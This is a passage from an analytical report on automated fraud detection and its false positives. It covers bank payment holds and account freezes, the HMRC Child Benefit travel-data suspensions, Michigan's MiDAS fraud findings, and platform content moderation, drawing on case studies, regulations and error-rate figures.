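over all the bins, where e is a bin's share of cases then and a is its share now. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means that little has changed and a total above 0.25 means a major shift. For the British move from shops to online orders in 2020, with one bin for each, the index is about 0.09. A monitor watching only that feature would have raised no alarm, although in the example above false alerts rose by nearly 40%.

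Monitoring inputs is quick because it doesn't require verdicts on individual cases, but it doesn't reveal why the inputs changed. A tenfold rise in automated logins would set off almost any monitor, whether the logins came from customers' assistants or from thieves with better software. Monitoring precision does use verdicts, but the table shows that precision can fall to the same 12% whether fraud has become rarer or thieves have become better at hiding.

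Retraining rebuilds the baseline from recent data, on the assumption that recent behaviour is mostly honest. If it isn't, the new baseline treats the fraud as normal, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. Retraining can also be too fast or too slow. The exchanges' five-minute average is in effect a baseline that retrains all day, and on 24 August it quickly absorbed panic prices. A model retrained on lockdown spending would have been wrong again once the shops reopened. A bank that uses two years of history has a baseline that adapts too slowly.

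A sudden jump in alerts can mean that honest customers have changed their behaviour, as in spring 2020, or that an attack is under way. The bank should raise its threshold in the first case and block more payments in the second. The evidence that distinguishes them usually comes from outside the payment data, such as a government announcement or a phone call to PayPal. Until someone has that evidence, it is usually safest to switch to milder actions. When precision falls from 40% to 4%, as in the table, holding payments for a day is no longer justified on average, but a one-hour delay or a message asking the customer to confirm still is.

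## What happens when banks block payments and freeze accounts?

A bank that suspects fraud can do anything from declining one payment to closing the account and reporting the customer. Customers tend to get less explanation for more severe actions, partly because the law forbids banks from discussing some of them.

### From a score to a secret report

The table follows the order of severity. A bank can skip steps, and it may report a customer while the account still works normally.

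| Response | Effect | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Software rates the payment within milliseconds | Nothing |
| Decline | One payment fails | That it failed, seldom why |
| Identity check | The payment waits for a passcode or approval in an app | That the bank wants confirmation |
| Hold | The money stays put for hours or days | In the UK, usually the reason and what the bank needs |
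| Freeze | No money can leave the account | Sometimes nothing until a payment fails |
| Closure | The customer must bank elsewhere | That the account has closed, perhaps never why |
| Report to the authorities | Police or a government agency receive the details | Nothing, where the law forbids disclosure |

Sometimes the customer gets the wrong explanation for a block. UCO Bank, an Indian lender, sets a limit for each account, and its internal rules call for an automatic block on payments once the account exceeds it. *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Singh, 2026), a Delhi High Court judgment, describes a firm that received ₹37 million under a new contract on 8 July 2026 and then could not transfer money out. The bank said that some identity formalities were pending. The firm completed an identity check on 10 July, but on 13 July its client cancelled the deal over the stalled payment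 and wanted the money back. The next day, the bank blamed incomplete identity checks and records missing from another branch. By August the two sides were in court, where the dispute turned out to be about the limit, which the bank had set the previous November, months before the contract existed. The bank did have reasonable questions about the account, but the firm refused to provide sales invoices and turnover figures, saying they were confidential.

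In other cases the law requires the bank to keep quiet. US banks must report suspicious activity to the federal authorities and may not tell the customer about the report. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against these rules, says on its page *Bank Account Closures* that customers whose accounts close after such a report may never find out why. Its examples of what can look suspicious include regular cash deposits and activity just under $10,000, both ordinary for a busy restaurant. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act similarly makes it an offence for bank staff to "tip off" a customer about a report.

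The secrecy keeps money launderers from finding out that someone is looking and then moving their funds or destroying evidence. But it also keeps an honest customer from correcting a mistake. The bank can still ask what a payment was for, but the customer may not realise how much depends on the answer.

### The case for acting quickly

A cardholder can dispute a fraudulent card payment, but a bank transfer is much harder to recover. In Britain, the Faster Payments system delivers most transfers almost instantly. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reports that Faster Payments carried 98% of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster manipulates the victim into sending the money. Over 230,000 such cases in 2023 led to losses of £459.7 million, about £2,000 per case.

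Fraudsters then pass the money through mule accounts, which are other people's accounts used to receive stolen money and send it on. The law firm AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud* points out that each transfer further separates the victim from the trail that investigators follow. A hold at the first or second bank may therefore be the last good chance to save the money.

An identity check does little when a fraudster has tricked a customer into sending money, because the real customer is making the payment and will pass. The Treasury wants banks to have time to "break the spell" of the fraudster, for example by phoning a man who is about to send his savings to someone he has met only online. A delay is useful even if the bank learns nothing new from its data.

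British banks stopped about 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, according to the UK Finance figures given earlier, though that percentage relies partly on the banks' own judgments about payments that never went through. Losses from online crime are still large. People in the United States reported $16.6 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2024. Indians lost about ₹225 billion to cybercrime in 2025, more than three quarters of it to investment scams, according to figures cited in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026).

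Banks also run a legal risk if they ignore their own fraud alerts. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the American lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau warn that recorded alerts may become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. This gives banks a reason to stop a payment even when they think the alert is probably wrong.

### How often banks stop honest customers

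Banks rarely publish the number of honest payments they refuse, and because of the selective-labels problem they may not know it.

*Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction Using Automated Feature Engineering* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year. If every customer made 600 payments a year and each affected customer had only one wrong decline, one in every 3,600 payments would be wrongly declined. The true rate is probably higher, since the same unusual customers tend to get flagged repeatedly.

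Wedge and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by giving the software more information about each cardholder's habits. They used an algorithm that automatically creates new measurements, called features, by applying simple operations such as counts and averages to a card's past payments. It produced 237 features for each payment, more than 100 of them about behaviour. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones.

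They tested the model on 1.852 million payments from a large multinational bank that were not used in training. It produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, for an estimated saving of €190,000. If one in five of the old system's alerts was right and the new model caught the same frauds, precision would have risen from 20% to about 35%. With the costs in the earlier break-even examples, that is enough to justify holding a payment for a day, which requires 17%, but not freezing an account, which requires 75%. The benefits were similar when the bank recalculated the historical features only every seven days, so a baseline can be useful even if it is a few days old.

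That result comes from one bank and is eight years old. Newer models are probably much better at catching fraud. In 2025, Stripe reported that a model trained on tens of billions of payments had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, thieves try many stolen card numbers to see which still work. But the figure measures only fraud caught, and a detector can catch more fraud while refusing just as many honest customers.

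In India, about 26 of 53 banks had adopted a tool called MuleHunter AI by February 2026, according to AMLEGALS. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* describes banks using language models to interpret free text and recordings alongside payment data, and criminals using similar models to imitate normal transactions. Neither source gives an error rate for these tools, so it isn't clear whether honest customers are better off than in 2018.

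### Freezes that last for weeks or months

The harm from a wrong freeze depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a freeze costs an honest customer £50 a day, but prevents a £500 theft if the account has been compromised. If the bank resolves the case in a day, freezing is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 9%. That threshold rises to 75% if the freeze lasts 30 days and 90% if it lasts 90 days. A longer freeze prevents little more theft, because a new password and a new card would have stopped the thief on the first day.

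The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that some banks froze accounts and left customers without access to their money "for weeks or months" (Grant, 2024, *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB*). Many institutions did not tell customers that they had frozen an account, and others gave no guidance on how to restore it. Some blocked calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts or sent the callers to recordings that offered no solution.

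Despite Grant's headline, the findings do not show how many of the frozen accounts belonged to honest people. The CFPB's complaint is valid either way, because a bank cannot learn whether a customer is honest unless the customer can reach the bank. The CFPB recommended simple remedies: automatic notices, clear instructions and a direct way to contact the bank.

A lawsuit against Bank of America alleges a much longer freeze. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says the bank suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it and still had the money frozen 18 months later. He says the freeze almost ruined the business, and he is suing to recover the money and win protections for other customers (Place, 2026, *Frozen or stolen?*). Banks have good reason to watch such businesses closely, because gold is easy to resell and hard to trace, but that would not by itself justify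 holding the money for 18 months.

Even a correct alert can affect an innocent person. Running mule accounts depends heavily on recruiting people who don't know what they are doing, for example through fake job offers. AMLEGALS writes that such people are as common among mules as those who know, so detecting a mule account reveals little about whether its owner is guilty. An innocent person can also be caught by selling something to a criminal. The Mainstream's *High Court ruling offers relief to small traders* (2026) describes a nursery owner in Faridabad, near Delhi, who sold a plant and a flower pot for ₹150 in November 2024. The payment drew his account into a cyber-fraud investigation, and the account stayed frozen for over a year, until a court restored it.

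Indian judges have objected to such freezes as disproportionate and as lacking legal authority. ThePrint's *Blanket, disproportionate freezing of bank accounts arbitrary* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Delhi High Court called blanket freezes on people who are neither accused nor suspected "manifestly arbitrary". Fox Mandal's *Unilateral Freezing of Bank Accounts Held Arbitrary and Unlawful* describes a case in which Indian Overseas Bank froze a machinery dealer's account after it received a payment of ₹2.3 million. The Allahabad High Court held that banks may not act as investigators or freeze accounts without legal authority, and ordered the bank to unfreeze the account and pay ₹50,000 in costs.

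### How long may a bank hold the money?

Britain and India have both set time limits on holds. The British rules let a bank delay a payment leaving a possible victim's account, while the Indian rules also cover money in the account of a possible money mule.

A British bank normally has until the end of the next business day to deliver a transfer. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allows a delay if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. The bank must establish those grounds within the normal deadline and may use the extra time only to make enquiries. The delay must end by the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.

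The Treasury's memorandum describes the extension as up to a further 72 hours, but a weekend makes it longer. If a customer orders a transfer on a Thursday, the ordinary deadline is the end of Friday and the extended deadline is the end of the following Wednesday, five days later. Under guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, the bank must pay as soon as its enquiries have cleared the payment, according to Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud*.

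By the end of Friday, the bank must also tell the customer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if it never makes the payment. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as missed investment gains. The rules apply only to sterling transfers within the UK, and a bank may not use them to delay whole categories of payments.

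Liability for interest and charges gives banks only a small incentive to avoid delaying honest payments. Suppose a four-day delay costs an honest customer £400 in trouble, and a scam would cost the victim £2,000. Counting everyone's costs, a delay is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 17%. But the bank might pay only £20 in interest and charges for the delay, while a scam would cost it £1,000, because the sending and receiving banks normally share the cost of reimbursing the victim. The bank would therefore save money on average by delaying payments with more than about a 2% chance of fraud, even though 49 of every 50 payments at that threshold would be honest. The requirement of reasonable grounds is the main thing stopping banks from using such a low threshold, but the regulations don't specify what probability of fraud meets it.

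The Treasury's best estimate is a modest net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, within a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. The best estimate averages about £11.6 million a year, or 2.5% of the losses from authorised push payment fraud in 2023. Banks and other payment providers would receive £96.6 million of the ten-year total.

On 4 August 2026, India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to issue a standard procedure for temporary debit holds, which stop money from leaving an account. The RBI published a draft in September, and EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) reports that it issued final rules for six kinds of bank on 27 November. The final rules set shorter deadlines for the customer and the bank than the draft did.

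| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide after an explanation | 10 days | 7 days |
| Time for the authorities to order a longer hold | 30 days | 30 days |
| Longest hold without such an order | 60 days | About 45 days, if the bank's own checks satisfy it |
| Takes effect | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The draft covered suspected mule transactions as small as ₹1,000, which is 2% of the ₹50,000 monthly salary in an example from Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). In that example, the account suddenly starts to receive and pass on several unusual payments for strangers, and the bank holds the amounts in question. Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* described the draft as a plan to freeze only the disputed sum, but the draft also let banks hold a whole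 account as a last resort in exceptional circumstances.

The final rules keep both options and state that "mechanical application of hold at account level shall be avoided", as quoted in Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). They also require approval at an appropriately higher level, so an alert alone cannot place a hold. If most alerts are wrong, the effectiveness of this check will depend largely on whether the approver has the time and information to reject them.

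Seven days is a short time to collect documents, especially for a customer who is travelling or ill. If she doesn't reply, or her answer doesn't satisfy the bank, it reports the case to the police and the 30 days begin. The end of the hold is also less certain than in the draft. The bank must lift it on the 31st day after the report only if no order has arrived and the bank is satisfied with its own further checks on the account, so a bank that remains suspicious could apparently keep the hold in place. Still, an 18-month freeze like the one Horn alleges would be about twelve times as long as the 45 days expected under the rules.

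Gupta doubts that every bank can apply the rules well. A large bank can run a fraud desk around the clock, but a small co-operative bank cannot, so a uniform standard may become a box-ticking exercise. In Singapore, by contrast, the police decide when to restrict the account of someone who is being deceived, and the bank carries out their order, though the bank will often be the first to notice that something is wrong.

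Promptly after placing a hold, Indian banks must tell the customer the reasons for it, how to have it removed and which officer to contact. The CFPB found much the same information missing in American freezes. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) reports that banks must also keep a record of each hold, including its dates and reasons, for five years. The FCA plans to collect data on the length and outcomes of British delays, at first on a voluntary basis. A regulator could use either set of records to count how many holds ended with the bank clearing the customer and measure how long those customers waited for their money.

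## What happens when governments stop benefits on a data match?

Banks usually stop a payment because of how the customer behaves, whereas benefits agencies more often act because two sets of records disagree. In 2025 the British tax authority suspended payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. About three in five turned out to be entitled to the money.

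### The match

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. A family with one child receives £27.05 a week in 2026-27. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and entitlement usually ends after eight weeks abroad. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, explains in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC relies on families to report a move. HMRC may receive a claim for a newborn and hear nothing more until the child is 16. It estimated total Child Benefit fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

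HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, national insurance numbers and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find families who had moved abroad without telling HMRC. The Home Office compared these details with airline passenger data and sent back a list of claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. In effect, the baseline was that residents who fly out also fly back.

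The records are a poor basis for applying that rule. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. At first the match also left out ferries and the Channel Tunnel, so a family that flew to France and came home by train could appear to have emigrated.

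Families in Northern Ireland who returned from abroad through Dublin also lost Child Benefit, because nobody routinely checks passports at the land border. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and came back through Dublin. HMRC wrote that it had "no record of your return" and stopped her payments.

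### A promising pilot

HMRC tested the match between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 of them as matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a government posting abroad, and experienced staff then searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the others still worked in the UK. That check cleared another 527. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it made enquiries, and found 2,245 of them ineligible.

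That is 61% of the enquiries, or 54% if the families cleared by the payroll check count as false alerts. Since the sample was random, it also gives a rough base rate. At least 1.1% of all claimants were receiving money after moving abroad, compared with more than half of those the match flagged. The match wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants, but at the pilot's rates, matching all 6.9 million claimant families would flag about 77,000 ineligible families and 67,000 eligible ones.

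HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects a return of at least £3 for every £1.

### What HMRC changed before the rollout

The rollout began in August 2025 without the initial payroll check. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time. It judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. Operational and policy staff decided this at a workshop in May, without a formal assessment of the risk to claimants.

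HMRC also wrote a longer form, with 73 questions over 14 pages, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, but did not test it. The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born.

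As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments at the same time as it wrote to the family. It told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment. But the policy was to suspend whenever an enquiry opened, so that person had little to decide, and in practice the match worked much like a trigger.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By then it was handling about 2,800 calls a week from affected families. One woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. Another, Tina Pearson, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC said she had moved. She thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped.

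HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, which restored payments to 5,327 families by mid-November. It let others confirm their eligibility by phone. It also apologised and paid the missing money. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* reports that an assessment before the launch had rated the risk of such errors "remote" and "tolerable".

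### How many of the families were eligible?

The auditors give these outcomes for the first rollout, as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Payments restored after the payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

The match's precision was therefore 38%, or 39% counting only the cases HMRC had settled. An update from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) also gives 39%, with 9,300 ineligible and 14,400 eligible by late July.

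The National Audit Office said in its press summary that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost their payments without warning. That appears to be the 8,829 in the table, which leaves out the families cleared by the payroll check. HMRC had suspended their payments too, so the full number is 14,156.

The press reported higher figures over the winter. The Detail gave 14,994 eligible families at the end of November, and *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) gave 17,048, or 71%, at the end of December. Both figures came from the government, but HMRC later found that they wrongly included cases it had screened out before opening any enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks's corrected figures are 10,800 for November and 12,800 for December. The final share of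 eligible families, 61%, is close to The Detail's 63% mostly by coincidence.

The early reports also made fraud look much rarer than it was. The Detail wrote in December that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the families ineligible. Parents who live in Britain call quickly when they notice the payments have stopped, but HMRC closes the cases of people who never answer only after the deadlines have passed. In Marks's table, 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by February.

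Even the final 39% is uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible parents who, like Pearson, distrusted the letter. Appeals have already changed a few hundred cases from ineligible to eligible. But the phone calls and the simpler payroll check made it easier to pass, so HMRC may also have cleared some people who had moved.

The match was also much less precise in Northern Ireland than the average suggests. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 82 families ineligible, a precision of 10%, compared with about 40% elsewhere. Dunton reports that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably covered only 140 cases there, and that this was too few to reveal the problem. But if the error rate in those cases was anywhere near 90%, 140 would have been enough to reveal it to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately.

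### Was it worth stopping the money first?

The scheme as a whole probably saved much more than it cost. HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It had assumed £128 million for the first year, but savings were lower because it found around 9,500 ineligible claims, not the 20,475 it had assumed. Each one was worth about £6,300, as forecast. Even if the five-year savings were half the forecast and the cost twice as high, the return would be about 3.5 to 1, still above the government's minimum.

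HMRC also argues that the alternative is to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, whereas the match led it to contact less than 2% of them. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said that HMRC was right to look for new methods and should not be discouraged, but had failed to balance detection against the effect on claimants. His office recommends that HMRC decide how much risk it will accept, monitor claimants' experience as well as fraud found, and make it easy for eligible people to prove their case. Parliament's Treasury Committee called the approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

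None of this justifies suspending payments on the first day. The £6,300 saved on a typical ineligible claim is more than four years of payments for one child, and HMRC would have saved nearly all of it by writing first and stopping the money a month later. A month's benefit for one child is about £117, so paying all 9,010 ineligible families for an extra month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child. That is about £75 for each of the 14,156 eligible families whose payments stopped, or about £124 if every family had two children.

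So the immediate suspension was worthwhile only if it did an eligible family less than about £100 of harm. That seems unlikely when the family lost its payments for weeks and had to find bank statements, school letters and medical records. HMRC can also ask an ineligible family to repay the extra month's payment, though it may struggle to collect the debt from someone abroad.

Since the second rollout began in March 2026, HMRC has also given families a month to reply before suspending payments. If they don't reply, it suspends payments and gives them another month before deciding. It has restored the initial payroll check, added ferry and rail data, excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and cut the required proof from four documents to two.

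By late July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, with almost half of the closed cases found ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but the new figure excludes people cleared by the payroll check. Without them, the first rollout's figure was already 49%. The first rollout suggests that the share will rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who never reply. The clearer improvement is that eligible families now keep their money while they answer. Marks expects the five-year savings to fall below the original estimate of about £350 million, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to recover some of the shortfall.

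### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than HMRC by automating findings of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with employers' records and, from October 2013 until August 2015, made these findings without human review.

One source of error was averaging income. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her income is about $460 a week, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that the agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and that the system recorded fraud if no reply came within ten days.

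The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a wrong finding on $1,000 of benefits created a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from that period and overturned about 70%. Software alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and about 85% of those were wrong. When staff had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is about half the rate for software alone but still very bad. The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automatic findings. Some people whose fraud findings were overturned may still have been paid too much by mistake.

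In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Social Security's check on phone claims

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration took a milder action against a much rarer problem. It began screening all benefit claims made by phone for signs of fraud, and required anyone flagged to prove their identity in person at an office. It expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%.

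The news outlet Nextgov/FCW reported the results in May 2025, citing an internal agency document. The agency had checked more than 110,000 claims and flagged fewer than 1%, and only two seemed highly likely to be fraudulent. If it flagged 1,000, the precision was about 0.2%. The checks also slowed retirement claim processing by 25%, partly because the agency held phone claims for three days to run them. If all 110,000 claims waited that long, the delays totaled about 165,000 days for each probable fraud.

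The check may have deterred some thieves from phoning, which those figures could not measure. A short delay to a pension is also much less harmful than a fraud penalty. But the delay affected everyone who phoned, including the 99% the agency never suspected. The agency soon dropped the routine hold.

### Who has to prove what

In all three programmes, the agency acted on a discrepancy in its records without having to establish the cause first, and the person affected then had to supply the evidence to undo the action. HMRC's claimants had to show that they lived in Britain, Michigan's claimants that they had not lied, and applicants flagged by Social Security that they were who they said they were.

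Shifting the burden of proof this way can be reasonable when the person has better evidence than the agency. A parent knows where she lives, and a bank statement may settle the matter in minutes. But HMRC already held payroll records that cleared 5,327 of the families whose benefits it suspended. Skipping that check saved staff time but took up the families' time.

Some of the proof was also hard or impossible to get. HMRC initially asked for tickets showing the return journey, but a woman who never boarded her flight had none. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that Eve Craven received her letter about 18 months after a five-day trip to New York. To get compensation, families also had to show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63, and cited the low total as a sign that the harm was limited.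 With 14,156 eligible families affected, it may equally mean that few applied.

The burden matters most when someone doesn't reply, because HMRC and Michigan both counted silence against the person. Silence is weaker evidence when more innocent people fail to answer. Suppose 38% of flagged families have emigrated, and 95% of those don't reply. If 10% of the eligible families don't reply either, a silent family has an 85% chance of having left. If a 73-question form raises that share to 30%, the chance falls to 66%, and a third of the families that lose their benefit for not replying are entitled to it.

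Failing to reply is almost no evidence of lying if the notice goes to an account that nobody reads. Suppose 20% of the people flagged in Michigan had lied, and that 80% of those who lied and 70% of the honest claimants missed the ten-day deadline. The chance that a claimant who missed it had lied would then be 22%, barely higher than the 20% before the agency sent the questionnaire.

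## What happens when platforms and AI companies remove content and close accounts?

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families over about three months. The eight largest social media platforms in the European Union make that many moderation decisions about every ten minutes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses their records of 630 million actions, filed in a public EU database between July and December 2025. Some actions only limited a post's audience, while others closed accounts. AI companies now run similar systems on private conversations to detect, among other things, plans to kill someone.

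### Fingerprints, classifiers and behaviour

A platform can search for copies of an image it has already identified as forbidden. Software reduces the image to a fingerprint, or hash, which is a string of bits that records its pattern of light and dark. It then compares the fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints of forbidden images. Suppose each fingerprint has 256 bits and the software accepts a match if at most 31 differ, so that a resized copy still matches. If the bits were random, the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would almost never be that similar. But real pictures share layouts, such as a face against a plain wall, so unrelated pictures can match. Raising the limit catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches.

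Fingerprint matching is still usually the most reliable method, because a match links the upload to material that someone has already judged. Most of its mistakes come from wrong entries on the list of fingerprints or from ignoring context. A terrorist video produces the same match whether a propagandist posts it or a journalist posts it to document an attack.

Detecting new material requires a classifier, which is less reliable, especially when the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. The same words may be a threat, a joke between friends or a line from a crime novel.

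Behavioural signals describe how an account acts rather than what it posts, such as how fast it sends friend requests or how many other accounts were opened on the same phone. They work best against organised networks. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. The signals are weak evidence about a single person, since a new phone and a trip abroad can look like a hijacked account. OpenAI uses such signals to guess whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), an adult wrongly treated as a teenager can prove their age through a verification company, so this mistake is fairly easy to correct.

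The mildest response is demotion, where a platform shows a post to fewer people and its author may never notice. Harsher steps are removal, a strike against the account, temporary suspension and permanent closure. The harshest is a report to the authorities. US law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), though it doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI says such a report may include information about the user, and that NCMEC reviews it and sends it to the police.

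Meta's apps sent more than 2.6 million of these reports in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million were about shared photos and videos, many of which fingerprint matching could detect. At least 660,000 others concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for pictures, which only a classifier, behavioural signals or a complaint could reveal. If one report in a thousand were wrong, there would be more than 2,600 wrong reports in three months, though one person can be the subject of several.

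### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's cloud storage. The pictures were new, so they could not match the fingerprint of any known image, but a classifier flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email and family photographs, and also his phone number, because Google was his phone company. The police searched his data and concluded that no crime had occurred. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022, and Google still refused to restore the account.

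The classifier correctly identified what the photographs showed but misclassified the father's reason for taking them. Google has staff check such flags before it reports anyone, but a reviewer who sees only the picture has no more evidence of the father's motives than the software had. The police also had the contents of his whole Google account, including his searches, location history and messages.

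### What the European records show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision and to publish reports with totals. In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, which should be the same in the database and the reports. It also shows the precision and recall that platforms report for their automated systems.

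| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53 million | 56 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 184 million | 96% | 93% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.2 million | 30 million | 86% | 0.15% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 20 million | 94% | 95% |
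| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million | 98% | 87% |
| X | None | 21 million | 99.8% | 99% |

With YouTube's ads included, the platforms' reports list about 794 million such actions, and the database lists about 625 million. The recall figures are also hard to trust. Taken literally, YouTube's figure means that its automated system misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, so the company may have measured something else. Facebook reports 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of violations, which is possible because most posts break no rule.

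The share of decisions that software makes alone is equally uncertain. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their reports describe extensive automation. X marked almost all of its records as manual but acted on almost all the content on the day it was created, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its removals worldwide above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten is a mistake. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all posts, not only of removals. But people made hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled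 the number of false positives.

The Commission reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. This 30% is not the error rate for all decisions, because most people never appeal and those who do are more likely to have a good case.

Independent reviewers also find many cases where platforms wrongly left content up. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that EU users can turn to when a platform rejects their complaint. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could review between April 2025 and March 2026. It also overturned 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up, including 70% of those about reported hate speech. These disputed cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest that a platform can't fix its moderation just by removing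 less or removing more. The threshold for removal may matter less than how well the platform's detectors distinguish content that breaks the rules from content that doesn't.

### When the whole account goes

Platforms often close an account only after several strikes, but mistakes about the same person are seldom independent. If they were, and one removal in ten were wrong, five strikes would all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. Appeals Centre Europe describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes who had a picture removed from Facebook even though its nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Software that misjudges one such picture will probably misjudge the next, so the photographer could get five strikes from the same error.

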